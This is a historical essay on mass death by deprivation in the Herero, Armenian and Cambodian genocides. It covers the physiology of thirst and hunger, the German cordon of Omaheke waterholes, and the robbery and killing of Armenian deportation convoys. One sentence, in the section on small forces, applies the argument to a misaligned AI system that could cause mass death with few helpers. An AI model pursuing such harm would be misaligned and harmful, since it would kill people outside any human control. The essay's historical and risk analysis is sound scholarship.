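# Mass death by deprivation in the Herero, Armenian and Cambodian genocides

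## The three genocides and what killing by deprivation means

Killing by deprivation means causing deaths by keeping people from water, food, shelter or medical care. It played a large part in three genocides: the German campaign against the Herero of South West Africa (from 1904), the Ottoman destruction of the Armenians (1915–16) and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia (1975–79). The perpetrators in all three also massacred and executed people in great numbers, but very many victims died of thirst, hunger, exhaustion or disease in places that armed men had driven them to or would not let them leave.

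### The three cases

The Herero were a cattle-herding people of perhaps 70,000 to 80,000 in what is now Namibia. Germany claimed the territory in 1884, and from 1893 its governor, Theodor Leutwein, set out to turn the African population into a labouring class for white settlers. Fraud, murder, rape and the seizure of land led to war, as Jürgen Zimmerer recounts in *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century* (2024). The Herero rose on 12 January 1904 and killed 123 Germans in the first raids. The German government gave the command to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, a veteran of colonial wars in East Africa and China, who wanted the Herero destroyed. On 11 August his troops fought a large part of the Herero nation, including families and herds, at Ohamakari near the Waterberg. Most of the Herero broke out and fled east into the Omaheke, a dry sandveld on the western edge of the Kalahari.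 The Germans drove them further in and occupied the waterholes along the edge of the Omaheke. At the start of October, Trotha ordered his men to shoot any Herero who came back. The government overturned the order in December and began interning the survivors. By then the Germans were also at war with the Nama, in the south of the colony, and the army occupied waterholes against them too.

The Ottoman Empire had some 2 million Armenian subjects in 1915 according to 1914-1918-online's *Armenian Genocide* (2015), or about 1.5 million according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Armenian Genocide (1915-16)*. The Committee of Union and Progress, the party of the Young Turks, ruled the empire, and in practice Enver, Talat and Cemal held power. Early in 1915 Enver lost three-quarters of an army to Russian troops and the winter on the Caucasus front, and the government blamed Armenian treachery.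 It disarmed the Armenian soldiers in its army and killed them. On 24 April it arrested leading Armenians in Istanbul, most of whom died within months. Officials then ordered Armenians out of one town after another, first near the front and later in almost every province. Soldiers and gendarmes marched them away in convoys, mostly of women, children and old men. The Special Organization, a paramilitary body that took in more than 10,000 convicts, attacked the convoys, as did local Kurds, Circassians and Turks. Survivors who reached the Syrian desert went into camps, where many starved and new massacres followed, until the autumn of 1916.

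The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communist movement led by Pol Pot, won a five-year civil war when they took Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975. Within hours they began driving the city's two million residents into the countryside, where they put them to work on earthworks and in rice fields. They called these town dwellers "new people", to distinguish them from the "base people", peasants who had already lived under the movement. Patrick Heuveline (2001), in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, writes that food went first to the troops, and abroad to pay for arms, and that by 1976 all civilians were short of it. Clinics lost their trained staff and their medicines. The regime also executed people connected with the old government, ethnic Vietnamese, Muslim Chams and suspects in its own party. Vietnamese troops drove it from the capital in January 1979. Nearly two million people had died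 under its rule, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Cambodia 1975–1979*. Untended crops and drought caused another famine later in 1979.

### Where deprivation meets direct killing

Direct killing is death by shooting, blows, drowning, burning or execution. A death certificate would usually distinguish it from deprivation, but the two can be harder to separate on the ground. Suppose a guard at a desert well shoots at anyone who comes near. The people he hits die by direct killing. Those who stay away die of thirst a day or two later, which is deprivation, even though the threat of being shot kept them from the water. The people he shot, in turn, came within range only because they were thirsty.

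Something close to this happened in the Omaheke. Trotha explained that his men should fire over the heads of women and children, "in order to force them to run away". Zimmerer points out that they could run only into the waterless country. A soldier who followed the order exactly would not shoot any women or children, but would still send them back to die.

Helen Fein's *Genocide by Attrition* (1997) describes the same connection in the Warsaw ghetto. In October 1941 the head of public health in German-occupied Poland told a meeting of about a hundred doctors that there were two ways to deal with the Jews of the ghetto: condemn them to die of hunger inside it, or shoot them. He said the result might be the same, but shooting was more intimidating. The doctors wanted to stop people slipping out of the ghetto, and people slipped out largely to get food. The chairman of the ghetto's Jewish council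 estimated that smugglers brought in 80 per cent of what entered. Shooting people at the wall therefore made the hunger inside worse.

Historians can still sort deaths by their immediate cause, which is the sensible rule for counting the dead. But if nine in ten victims died of thirst, historians can infer little from that figure about how many armed men it took to keep the victims from water.

### Genocide by attrition

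Fein, who directed the Institute for the Study of Genocide in New York, used "genocide by attrition" to describe a process in which a state strips a group of its political, civil and economic rights, the group then loses the things it needs to stay healthy, and mass death follows. Her three cases were the Warsaw ghetto, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and southern Sudan from 1983 to 1993. None of the three began with a food shortage. In Sudan, government-armed militias took an estimated half a million to a million cattle from the Dinka, the largest people of the south. The famine came afterwards, while the country was exporting sorghum.

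More contentiously, Fein argues that people can be dying in large numbers before anyone has officially marked their group for destruction. About one in five of the Jews in the Warsaw ghetto had died by July 1942, before the mass deportations to the death camps, and mass death there began before the order for the "Final Solution" had generally gone out. She finds the same pattern in Cambodia and Sudan. Her explanation is that the victims were already outside the "universe of obligation", the circle of people to whom officials think they owe anything. Some historians read Warsaw differently, as the unplanned result of decisions by middle-ranking officials, including doctors who wanted to wall off typhus. Fein replies that this mistakes an intermediate cause for the underlying one, because the doctors could settle on a sealed ghetto without enough food only if they were not trying to keep the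 people inside alive. That seems right about how officials come to approve such a policy, but it leaves open how far ahead anyone had planned the deaths.

Cambodia is one of Fein's own examples. The Herero case partly fits her sequence, since Trotha's October proclamation opens with the statement that the Herero "have ceased to be German subjects". But "attrition" describes it badly, because the word suggests a slow wearing down and thirst in the Omaheke killed quickly. The Armenian deportations combined hunger with massacre from the first weeks. "Killing by deprivation" is the broader term and covers both quick and slow cases.

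Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, wrote that it "does not necessarily mean the immediate destruction of a nation". The Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, also covers slower destruction. Its Article II, reproduced in the UN's *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, lists five kinds of act, beginning with killing members of the group. The third, the conditions-of-life clause in Article II(c), is "deliberately inflicting on the group conditions of life" that are "calculated to bring about its physical destruction in whole or in part". A perpetrator can therefore commit genocide without shooting anyone. All five acts count only if the perpetrator means to destroy a "national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such", and proving that intent is a separate legal problem when the victims died of hunger. The protected groups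 also exclude political groups and social classes, which makes the definition harder to apply to Cambodia, where most of the dead were Khmer like their rulers.

### How thirst, hunger, exposure and infection kill

The body runs out of water first. Tipton and Montgomery (2025) estimate in *The physiology of survival* that a person resting in mild conditions loses about 1.5 litres a day through the skin, breath and urine. Metabolism replaces roughly half a litre of that, so the person needs to drink about a litre. Someone walking in hot country may need four litres or more a day, because physical work can cause sweat losses of up to two litres an hour.

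Without that water, the body first maintains blood volume by drawing on fluid in and around the cells. Losing more than about 5 per cent of body weight can cause headache and light-headedness. At 8 to 10 per cent, the person is weak and faint, with a fast, feeble pulse. Salts become concentrated in the remaining fluid, the cells malfunction, and delirium may set in. Finally, blood pressure falls, the circulation collapses and the organs fail. In a hot climate this can take as little as three days. The review *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* puts survival without water at about seven to ten days in average conditions.

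Heat also kills by itself. According to *Desert Related Death*, overheating is the most common environmental cause of death in deserts, usually once body temperature passes about 40.6 °C. Dehydration raises body temperature and makes heat illness more likely, so on a desert march it would often be impossible to tell which of the two killed someone. Cold kills more in combination with hunger, because shivering can use up the liver's store of carbohydrate within a day and a starving body regulates its temperature poorly.

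Hunger takes much longer to kill. An adult uses about 2,400 kilocalories a day in normal activity and about 1,400 at rest. Without food, the body burns its carbohydrate in the first few days, lives mainly on fat for some weeks, and then consumes the protein in its muscles, including the heart. Metabolism also slows, and over four weeks the rate of protein loss can fall to a quarter of what it was. According to Tipton and Montgomery, someone who has water but no food usually dies in 40 to 60 days. On a partial ration the same decline can take months, but forced labour shortens it because the body needs more energy while the ration stays the same. Hunger also makes thirst worse, because breaking down protein produces urea, and the kidneys need about 50 millilitres of water to excrete each gram.

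Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, in *What do people die of during famines* (2002), a study of the Irish famine of the 1840s, conclude that most famine victims, past and present, die of infectious disease before they starve to death. This is partly because hunger weakens the body. Mild undernourishment may harm immunity less than people once assumed, but past a certain threshold hunger badly impairs the immune system. Starvation also damages the gut, as do the spoiled or unfamiliar things that hungry people eat. Famine also exposes people to more infection. Those who leave home to look for food meet diseases to which they have no resistance, and they leave behind their cooking pots, washing places and whatever latrines they had. Those who stay grow too weak to haul water or clean. The Irish used the name "road fever" for the typhus, typhoid and relapsing fever that travelled with the destitute.

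Spears, Conley and Mazurana (2021), in *Gender, Famine, and the Female Mortality Advantage*, reviewed 25 famines and also found that infection was the main cause of death, with one exception. In Greece during the Second World War, most deaths came from starvation, and disease added little. The German and Italian occupiers had restricted movement, so few people migrated. The Dutch famine of 1944–45 also passed without major epidemics, and there people mostly stayed where they were and had a working health system. The perpetrators of the three genocides, by contrast, uprooted people, crowded many of them together and left them without doctors. In such conditions, infection would probably arrive well before anyone had gone 40 days without food. A death from typhus or dysentery in a camp without clean water is as much a death by deprivation as one from starvation.

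Death rates in famines are often highest among children under five and the elderly. Small children need more food for their size because they are growing, and their immune systems are immature. Old people often already have chronic illnesses. *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* found that the famine there hit infants hardest, and that their deaths from digestive diseases rose tenfold. In Cambodia, Heuveline writes, mortality among the relocated "new people" was worst for the sick, the elderly and the youngest children. But where malaria or cholera was the main killer, as in several Asian famines, mortality rose most among older children and adults. In Greece, children did comparatively well because schools ran soup kitchens. Women also outlive men of the same age in most famines. Still, because the Ottoman authorities killed the Armenian men first, the convoys held many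 young children and old people, the groups that hunger and infection usually kill soonest.

### The claim about small forces

In its official history of the Herero war, published in 1906–07, the German General Staff wrote with some pride that "the waterless Omaheke was to complete what German arms had started". The general claim is that small forces could cause very large death tolls because surroundings, distance or hunger caused many of the deaths. If this is true, a shortage of people willing to kill limits mass death less than one would hope. That would apply to any perpetrator with too few helpers, including a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend).

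Physiology partly supports the claim. Three days in the heat without water can kill a person, and nobody has to touch the victim. But somebody has to guard the waterhole for those three days and for as long afterwards as people might return. Germany deployed several thousand soldiers in South West Africa, and they could not watch the whole edge of the desert, partly because typhus and malaria were spreading among them. Small groups of Herero kept getting through. In November 1904 Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, wrote that one could approve of Trotha's intentions, but that he lacked the power to carry them out. Zimmerer, who has no doubt that this was genocide, considers the official picture of an unstoppable military machine misleading.

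So the claim depends on two separate quantities, the share of victims who died of deprivation and the number of people needed to keep them deprived. A regime could starve most of its victims and still need an official in every village to control the rice.

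## Expulsion into waterless land (Herero, 1904)

By the middle of 1904 the Herero had largely stopped attacking. In January they had cut railway and telegraph lines, and in March and April they had ambushed German columns in dense thorn bush, where heavy guns were of little use. Then Governor Leutwein seemed willing to make peace, as he had after earlier risings, and the Herero withdrew to the Waterberg to wait for talks. The Waterberg is a long sandstone plateau with springs along its foot and enough grazing and water for thousands of families to camp there for weeks with their cattle. It also stands close to the edge of the Omaheke sandveld. *Access and Destruction*, Kalb's study of how climate and terrain affected the war, calls the Waterberg a relatively safe spot partly for that reason, presumably because the Herero knew the sandveld and the Germans did not.

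When Trotha arrived in June to take command, Leutwein urged him to negotiate with the Herero, arguing that the colony needed them as labourers. Trotha replied that South West Africa was supposed to be a colony for white settlers, who should do the work themselves, and no talks took place. He planned to surround the Herero at the Waterberg and destroy them in one battle.

### Supplying the army

The Germans took three months to get their forces to the Waterberg. Nearly everything they needed came through Swakopmund, where ships unloaded at a single concrete pier, the Mole. Heavy rain in the interior had washed sand, mud and brushwood down the Swakop River into the sea. In February 1904 most of the sand still lay near the river mouth. By May the current had carried it north to the outer wall of the Mole, and in June it began to form a sandbank at the tip. Late that month six steamships were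 waiting to unload. By September ships could use the Mole for only four or five hours a day, at high water, down from twelve to fourteen.

From late July, crews landed cargo on rafts instead. They towed horses and oxen towards the beach and pushed them into the surf to swim the rest of the way. In one early attempt, only two of five animals reached the beach, and boats rescued the other three. With better rafts and a steam engine, the crews landed 326 animals on their best day in September.

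The railway ran inland only as far as Windhoek, and floods and Herero attacks had broken it earlier in the year. Away from the line, ox wagons carried everything. Isaac Magadi, a driver from the Cape Colony, testified that his party travelled for two months before it reached the fighting. Water was so scarce that they often stopped for four or five days to rest the oxen. Sending more soldiers did not solve the supply problem, because feeding them required still more wagons.

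Many of the soldiers were also ill. The disease that German reports called "typhus" was typhoid, which spreads through water contaminated by the stool or urine of infected people. A medical order of 1904 forbade the troops to drink unboiled water and told them to filter it first if it was cloudy. This was hard for men who sometimes dug for hours to get a little foul or salty water. Kalb cites an estimate that disease killed 725 German soldiers during the war, 450 of them from typhoid. The army also had no reliable maps of the country away from the main routes, and it relied partly on Damara, another people of the colony, to find water.

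### The failed encirclement of 11 August

*An Unresolved Issue* (Eckl, Häussler and Akawa, 2024) quotes at length from the diary Trotha kept throughout the campaign. At six in the morning on 11 August, he ordered an attack from several sides, on a front of about 80 km. Deimling's force came from the west, and Major von der Heyde's was to close in from the east. Trotha was with the troops at Ohamakari, facing the main body of the Herero.

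Heyde's men had lost their way in the dark the night before. Against Trotha's explicit orders, they marched north towards the sound of gunfire and got into a fight that kept them from reaching Ohamakari. The day went so badly elsewhere that Trotha believed for a while that he had lost a division and his own headquarters. That night, the Herero moved east past Heyde's force, which was in no condition to stop them.

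Eckl and colleagues reject the claim, made by some writers, that Trotha left the way into the desert open on purpose. His diary supports them, since the entries for 12 to 14 August suggest that his plan had failed. On 12 August he wrote that his men had nothing to eat, "but it will be done". The next day one of his own divisions mistook his headquarters for a Herero position and fired on it. He concluded that encirclement was no longer possible and that the most he could do was prevent the Herero from settling in the area again. On 14 August he added that he could not race after them without food.

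### Too many people for the wells

The Herero had long travelled through the Omaheke, but in small groups that moved with the seasons, which the sandveld's water could support. Rain collects in shallow pans for part of the year. When the pans dry out, travellers depend on wells and on holes dug in the sand, where water seeps in slowly from the sides. A hole might supply one family and its animals overnight, and if they then move on, it can refill before anyone else needs it.

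In August 1904 a large part of the Herero nation arrived at once, late in the dry season and with its cattle. An ox in hot weather drinks about 40 litres a day, perhaps ten times as much as a person on the march. A family with twenty cattle would have needed about 800 litres a day for them. If it had abandoned the cattle, it would have needed far less water but lost the milk and meat it lived on. The first people to reach a well could empty it, and those behind them then had to wait or walk on to the next one.

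Major Ludwig von Estorff, who commanded one of the pursuing units, found "heaps of cattle that had died of thirst" around the wells. The cattle had reached the water with the last of their strength but had not been able to drink in time. The Herero men had dug "with feverish haste", he wrote, but the waterholes became fewer and the water in them scarcer. The Herero fled from one waterhole to the next and lost almost all their cattle and "very many people".

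In *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*, Zimmerer reads the cattle in this passage as code for dying people. He may be right, though Estorff mentions the human deaths openly a few lines later. The cattle also matter in their own right. Animals that die beside a well with water in it have died because too many others were trying to drink, which suggests that the herds were overwhelming the supply.

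Estorff's memoir should be read with some caution. He wrote it after Trotha's death and presents himself as a strong critic of the general, whereas Trotha seems to have known him as an obedient officer. But Trotha's diary confirms the memoir's account that Estorff proposed showing the Herero mercy and Trotha refused. On 23 September Trotha noted that Estorff wanted to negotiate, dismissed this as a bid to become governor, and wrote, "Everything will be shot to death!"

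Herero survivors described the same flight. Andreas Kukuri recalled in 1953 that there was plenty of sand, but "green trees and water were not there". His people went on into the middle of the veld until cattle and people died of thirst. Some cut the throats of their cattle to drink the blood, or squeezed liquid from the contents of the animals' stomachs. Another survivor told a missionary that the wind had blown sand over "the tracks and tears", and that nobody could tell how it had been. The German lieutenant Maximilian Bayer found places where people had dug into the sand without reaching water.

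The pursuit made the water shortage much worse, and in this phase German soldiers caused deaths from thirst chiefly by keeping the Herero moving. A slow well can water a large group that stays beside it for several days. The Herero could not stay, because German patrols supplied from bases outside the Omaheke followed them from waterhole to waterhole. Anyone who fell behind risked meeting a patrol, and Bayer recalled hearing shots in the thorn bushes whenever soldiers came upon stragglers.

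The pursuers and their horses were also hungry and thirsty, according to one German account. Trotha complained in October that he could no longer bear the sight of corned beef. He still hoped to catch the Herero and fight another battle, but his troops were bad at surprising them. On 27 September he recorded that one column had camped 10 km from the people it was supposed to attack, with a hundred fires blazing. Estorff's column had announced its own arrival with signal calls, and a lieutenant had ridden ahead and driven off some cattle. Trotha added sourly that the Herero were still supposed to be sitting there after all this.

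### From pursuit to cordon

A few days later Trotha gave up the chase. Eckl and colleagues write that his order of 2 October turned a war of movement into a war of position. His troops no longer had to catch the Herero. They could leave them in the sandveld and hold the water at the edge of the desert, which anyone trying to return home would need. Trotha had written in August that he could at most stop the Herero from resettling the area, and this now became the main operation. Kalb writes that he turned the failed encirclement into a "ploy of war". Historians disagree about whether he had wanted to exterminate the Herero from the start, but this method resulted from the failed encirclement.

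In the order, Trotha told the Herero to leave the country or he would force them out with cannon. Within German territory his men would shoot any Herero, "with or without a firearm, with or without livestock". He would no longer take in women and children, but would drive them back or have his men fire on them. He offered 1,000 marks for each captured chief and 5,000 for Samuel Maharero, the paramount chief. The Botswana National Archives hold the text in Otjiherero, the Herero language, and *The great General of the Kaiser* reproduces it in answer to writers who deny that the order existed.

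This was formally an expulsion, but the border of the nearest foreign territory to the east, British Bechuanaland (now Botswana), lay more than 350 km from the Waterberg, across the Omaheke. Someone walking 30 km a day would need about twelve days to get there, far longer than a person can live in that heat without water. Zimmerer therefore considers the talk of expulsion to be camouflage. He cites a letter to the General Staff two days later, in which Trotha wrote that "the nation as such must be destroyed" and that if he could not manage this in battle, he would expel the Herero by continued operations.

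Trotha also described the cordon in this letter. He wrote that his troops had occupied the waterholes from Grootfontein in the north to Gobabis in the south, and that columns were constantly on the move. They would find the small groups already coming back west and "gradually finish them off".

Popular accounts often make the line of posts sound more solid than it was. The online encyclopaedia BlackPast reports that the Germans built a 200-mile fence that locked the Herero into the desert. Grootfontein and Gobabis are about 330 km apart, or just over 200 miles, so the figure may well be the length of the line of posts. Trotha mentions no fence in his letter, and he would have had less need of roving patrols if he had built one. An army that could barely bring up its own food is also unlikely to have carted several hundred kilometres of fencing to the edge of the Omaheke. The article's figure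 of nearly 8,000 Herero at the Waterberg looks doubtful too, since a large part of a nation of 70,000 to 80,000 had gathered there.

Germany had too few soldiers to form the unbroken human chain that other accounts describe. One soldier every ten metres along that line would have required 33,000 men on duty at any moment, and Germany had several thousand in the whole colony. Trotha did not need a chain, because people coming out of the sandveld were desperate to drink, and a few armed men at a well could turn them back as long as no other water was within reach.

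Zimmerer documents that the Germans occupied the wells. It is often claimed that they also poisoned them, but Kalb describes poisoned waterholes as something German soldiers themselves feared, and he leaves open whether the danger was "real or imagined". This does not rule out that some Germans fouled wells, but poisoning would have been an odd way to run the cordon, because the men and horses at each post had to drink there.

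### How the cordon failed

Some Herero crossed the desert. Samuel Maharero was among them, "riding with horses of hunger" in the words of Herero oral tradition, and according to BlackPast he led about 1,000 people into Bechuanaland. The number is uncertain, but Estorff also wrote that some Herero escaped through the sandveld into British territory. Trotha could not reach them there. In March 1905 Trotha heard of an alleged offer to hand over Samuel Maharero for 10,000 pounds, and he opposed accepting it because the chief had become a British subject.

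Others came back west. The Germans had occupied all the waterholes they knew of, but local people knew others, and one German report complained that they kept them secret. This probably helps explain how small groups could slip between the posts when a whole nation with its herds could not have. A few people without cattle need little water, and they can travel at night and stop at waterholes the soldiers haven't found.

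On 5 December 1904, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the German parliament about "half-starved and thirsty bands of Hereros now pouring out of the deserts". He said his government was neither so cruel nor so foolish as to think that shooting them down was the only way to restore order. Trotha read the speech in a newspaper in January and took "foolish" as a personal insult. He wanted to challenge the chancellor to a duel, and the Kaiser had to stop him.

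The troops on the cordon were meanwhile running short of food. Their posts were in the driest part of the war zone, at the far end of the army's wagon routes. In mid-November Major von Mühlenfels, stationed in the east of the Omaheke, telegraphed that he had no rations. On 7 December he asked Trotha to relieve him, saying he could no longer take responsibility for men who were so ill and badly fed. Trotha refused. Four days later Mühlenfels learned that there would be an agreement with the Herero after all, and he then wanted to stay. Eckl and colleagues conclude that supplies had not been his real reason for wanting to leave. Another officer, Heydebreck, had already turned against the campaign in early November. Estorff later said that it had made him a "hangman", and he called the policy as foolish as it was cruel.

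The Nama leader Hendrik Witbooi had supported the Germans until October, when he too went to war against them. According to the chronology *The Colonial Period*, he changed sides because of the number of people the Germans had killed and their ruthlessness, especially after the Waterberg. If so, Trotha's treatment of the Herero helped cause the second war that made it impossible for him to keep so many troops on the edge of the Omaheke.

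The order nevertheless stood for about two months. Leutwein, still governor, clashed with Trotha over reported Herero offers to submit. Trotha won the argument in November, and Leutwein left the colony. *The Prusso-German General Staff and the Herero Genocide* (Grawe, 2020) shows that the General Staff in Berlin protected Trotha from civilian critics. It broadly shared his views about annihilating the Herero and also wanted to save the army's reputation after unexpected losses. The German public could apply little pressure because the order did not become widely known in Germany until early 1905.

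On 23 November Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, asked Bülow to have the order revoked, and the Kaiser agreed in December. Zimmerer sees little humanity in the decision. Berlin feared that other countries would use the order as propaganda. The cordon was also not holding, so the Germans now had to persuade the Herero to surrender to stop them from filtering back into the colony.

Trotha learned of the decision on 9 December and wrote in English in his diary, "Bluff! I'm bluffed at the least!" He drafted his resignation on New Year's Eve and tore it up the next day. In December, under pressure from Berlin, Estorff made what Kalb calls the first genuine attempt to negotiate. Missionaries then set up collection points for the Herero still in the bush. The missionaries at Omaruru recorded that many arrived so emaciated that it was hard to understand how they had managed the journey.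 The army sent the Herero from the collection points to prison camps.

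## Marches without supplies (Armenian deportations, 1915)

Unlike the Herero, who fled into the Omaheke from a battlefield near its edge, most Ottoman Armenians lived hundreds of kilometres from any desert, in towns and villages with rivers, markets and stored grain. A Danish woman who worked for the German Red Cross in Harput, in eastern Anatolia, recalled that bread was plentiful and cheap, and meat abundant, in the year after the deportations began. Her statement appears in Viscount Bryce's *The Treatment of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire* (1916), a collection of eyewitness documents published in London while Britain was at war with the Ottomans. Its wartime publication is a reason for some caution, but many of the witnesses were Americans, whose country was still neutral, or worked for missions from Germany, the Ottomans' ally.

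To starve people from a place like Harput, the government had to take them away from their food. Robbery and neglect on the road then kept them from getting more.

### The order to leave

Talat, the interior minister, directed the deportations by coded telegram. Sarafian (2011), in *Talaat Pasha's Report on the Armenian Genocide*, cites a May 1915 circular that ordered the complete removal of Armenians from three eastern provinces, Erzurum, Van and Bitlis. On 20 June Talat extended the order to Trabzon, Sivas, Diyarbekir, Janik on the Black Sea, and the province around Harput.

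The time people had to prepare depended on where they lived. In Sivas, Governor Muammer told the heads of the Armenian Apostolic and Catholic churches on 1 July that their congregations would be sent to Mesopotamia. The first convoy left on 5 July and another followed every day until the 18th, each from a different district of the city. *Hasanchelebi* (Sukiasyan, 2024) takes these details mainly from a book by the survivor Garabed Kapigian, who counted 37,000 deportees, but the government's figure for the central district of Sivas was 21,446.

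Officials gave about a hundred villages around Erzurum two hours' notice, according to *Vilayet of Erzeroum*, another chapter of Bryce's collection. People in the town had fifteen days. Some of these families left with five or more loaded ox-carts, and 150 Armenians stored over 900 bales of goods with an American missionary, Robert Stapleton. In Harput, where people had only a few hours, Turkish buyers paid two or three piastres (about five British pence) for a sewing machine. The deportation orders promised transport, but in Sivas province the authorities often provided too little or none.

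Even fifteen days of preparation did not help the deportees for long. About 15,000 people from Erzurum and places along the road reached Erzincan, some 190 km away, with their bullock carts. The authorities then sent them along a mountain route that had only footpaths, instead of the carriage road through Sivas. They had to leave the carts behind, and an Armenian in the transport service brought 3,000 of the carts back to Erzurum. From then on, each family had only the food it could carry or buy.

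In an account that defends the deportations, the Grand National Assembly of Turkey points out that the government at first exempted Catholic and Protestant Armenians. For many, the exemption came too late or did not last. In August the governor of Erzurum told a visiting American consul that he now had instructions to let Catholics and Protestants stay, but could not recall those who had already gone. Sarafian concludes that the authorities deported most Catholic and Protestant Armenians between 1915 and 1917.

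### Killing the men

The army had already conscripted many of the men, so their families faced the march without them. In *Ambassador Morgenthau's Story* (1918), Henry Morgenthau, the American ambassador in Constantinople, wrote that the authorities sent 2,000 disarmed Armenian soldiers from Harput towards Diyarbekir. Their guards starved them so that they would be too weak to resist or run away, while government agents went ahead to tell Kurdish tribesmen that the column was coming. Hunger made the soldiers easier to kill by hand, whereas in the Omaheke the threat of gunfire had kept people from water.

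In Harput the police arrested civilian men several hundred at a time and sent them off at night. On 6 July gendarmes, the rural police, marched about 800 of them towards the mountains, roped together in groups of fourteen. The men had no food or water. The next day the gendarmes took them to a valley and shot nearly all of them.

Elsewhere the men left with their families and died on the road. The second convoy from Erzurum travelled without serious incident until it reached the entrance to the Kemah gorge, beyond Erzincan. There, gangs of irregulars sorted the convoy into groups and took away several hundred men, according to the ANI Armenian Research Center's *The Second Convoy from Erzurum*.

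Men from the Sivas convoys were killed at Hasançelebi, a village in a narrow valley on the road to Malatya. Sukiasyan reconstructs what happened there from survivors' memoirs. When a convoy had made camp, up to a thousand villagers came in, pretending to trade, and robbed the women. Gendarmes and armed Kurdish villagers then searched the tents for men and locked them in a barn and another building. At night they tied the men in pairs, led them to a ravine and killed them, mostly with axes and knives. Kapigian thought that 300 to 500 men from each of fifteen Sivas convoys died there, which would make 4,500 to 7,500 in all.

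These were direct killings, and they made deprivation deadlier for the survivors. A woman with three small children could not easily leave them to look for water, guard a donkey at night or carry a child who could no longer walk. Robbers also had less reason to fear a convoy without men, and many convoys met them repeatedly.

### What the deportees lost next

One woman's account in Bryce's collection traces these losses almost day by day. She left a small town half an hour from Harput on 4 July, with about 600 families and all their cattle and property. At first the deportees could still bargain with their guards. On the second night, when the only water had blood in it, they promised the guards money for a better road and clean water.

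On the fourth day the gendarmes told the men to register at an inn and choose their destination. None of those who went came back. The gendarmes arrested the other men and the boys over 16, and beat the women until they walked on without the men and boys. On the seventh day they took the women's money and jewellery, supposedly for safe keeping, and returned between 5 and about 20 piastres to each woman. Two days later they took silks and anything else of value from the clothes and bedding.

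The gendarmes took the cattle as well when the convoy came near Diyarbekir. The women then sat outside the city walls in the sun for 24 hours. Men from the city carried off young girls and attacked the convoy three times that night to take more. The next day the survivors walked for six hours without finding water.

The deportees had started with milk, meat and things to sell. By the time they reached the hottest and driest part of the route, they had little to eat and almost nothing to trade for food or water. Even without orders, the gendarmes' greed was enough to starve them, as long as nobody issued rations or punished the theft.

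### Seventy days from Harput to Aleppo

An anonymous memorandum in the same collection describes another convoy's journey from Harput to Aleppo. The convoy set out with 3,000 people, mostly women and children, along with seventy policemen and an influential Turk named only as K. Bey. On the second day K. Bey took 400 liras from the deportees for safekeeping, promised to protect them as far as Urfa, and ran away with the money. On the third day Kurds and Arabs began to carry off women and girls. On the ninth, the horses that the deportees had paid to hire as far as Malatya were taken back. They hired ox-carts, and a few bought donkeys and mules, which thieves then took.

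Near Malatya, the policemen collected another 200 liras from the deportees for protection, then deserted them. Two days later, Kurds led away 150 men and boys and killed them. A convoy from Sivas, Eğin and Tokat joined the survivors the same day, bringing the total to 18,000. Villagers and successive escorts robbed them for weeks. On the fifty-second day, robbers took their clothes, and the deportees walked on naked under the sun.

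The deportees then spent five days without bread or water, and hundreds died of thirst. When the rest reached a fountain, the policemen now guarding them would not let them drink and instead sold the water for one to three liras a cup, sometimes taking the money and giving nothing. A lira was worth about 100 piastres, so a cup cost at least as much as thirty sewing machines had sold for in Harput. The women whom gendarmes had left with 5 to 20 piastres could not have bought a cup.

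Only 300 people were left when the convoy reached Viranşehir on the sixtieth day. Four days later, their captors killed the remaining men and the sick. The others walked on to Ras al-Ayn, a station on the Baghdad railway, where the government gave them bread for the first time since Harput. The bread was inedible, and after two days the government gave them none for three days. The local governor demanded three liras from each person for himself and one for the train ticket. On the seventieth day, 150 women and children reached Aleppo, including 35 who had started from Harput.

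The route was too short to explain losses on this scale. From Harput through Malatya, Kâhta and Viranşehir to Ras al-Ayn is a little over 300 km in straight lines, and perhaps 500 km on mountain paths. The convoy took 65 days, averaging less than 8 km a day, while healthy adults with food could have walked it in about three weeks. The guards halted the convoy, and at Malatya they turned it back after an hour. Every extra day used up food and gave robbers another chance. Nobody could have survived 65 days without eating, so the survivors must have bought, begged or found food. The robberies therefore also killed people who were never struck, by leaving them without the means to buy food.

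The memorandum has weaknesses. Bryce's editor was unsure whether the convoy left in June or July. Few people could walk naked in that heat for five days without water, so some of them probably found a little, or the time was shorter. The deaths it describes total far fewer than 17,700. Some of the missing may have died in massacres it omits, and others may have gone elsewhere when guards divided the convoy. The figure of 18,000 could also be too high. But other witnesses independently describe the same robberies, the killing of the men and the lack of rations. A foreign resident who visited convoys from Erzurum and Erzincan at Harput also found only a small part of those who had set out.

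That visitor did see the government issue scanty rations. When the deportees rushed towards the food, the guards beat them back with clubs, sometimes hard enough to kill.

### The railway and the western provinces

Western Anatolia had a railway, and many deportees from there travelled at least part of the way to Syria by train. They generally fared better than those from the east. In 1917, Talat had officials count the Armenians still in the empire and compared the results with their number in 1914. Sarafian has rearranged the figures to show how many Armenians from each province the officials found anywhere in the empire.

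| Home province | Armenians in 1914 | Counted anywhere in 1917 | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erzurum | 125,657 | 3,364 | 97% |
| Harput (Mamuretülaziz) | 70,060 | 2,201 | 97% |
| Sivas | 141,000 | 12,090 | 91% |
| Bursa | 59,038 | 12,882 | 78% |
| Izmit | 56,115 | 13,435 | 76% |
| Konya | 13,078 | 7,372 | 44% |
| Kütahya | 4,023 | 4,089 | none |

Armenians from Bursa fared better than those from Sivas, although officials deported about 95 per cent of Bursa's Armenians. The difference must therefore come mostly from what happened after departure.

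A train could cover in a day or two a distance that took a convoy weeks on foot, so its passengers needed less food and water. They also did not have to stop at places like Hasançelebi. But speed is only part of the explanation, because many western deportees never reached Syria. Among deportees whom officials found outside their home province, 63 per cent of those from Bursa and 46 per cent of those from Izmit were in Konya, on the railway in central Anatolia. Officials also counted 1,152 Armenians working on the unfinished line through the Taurus mountains.

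The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Talat left Erzurum, Harput and the other eastern provinces out of the survey because he had ordered their governors to remove every Armenian. Armenians who were hiding there or living in Muslim households therefore count as missing. The figures also include deaths in Syria after the marches.

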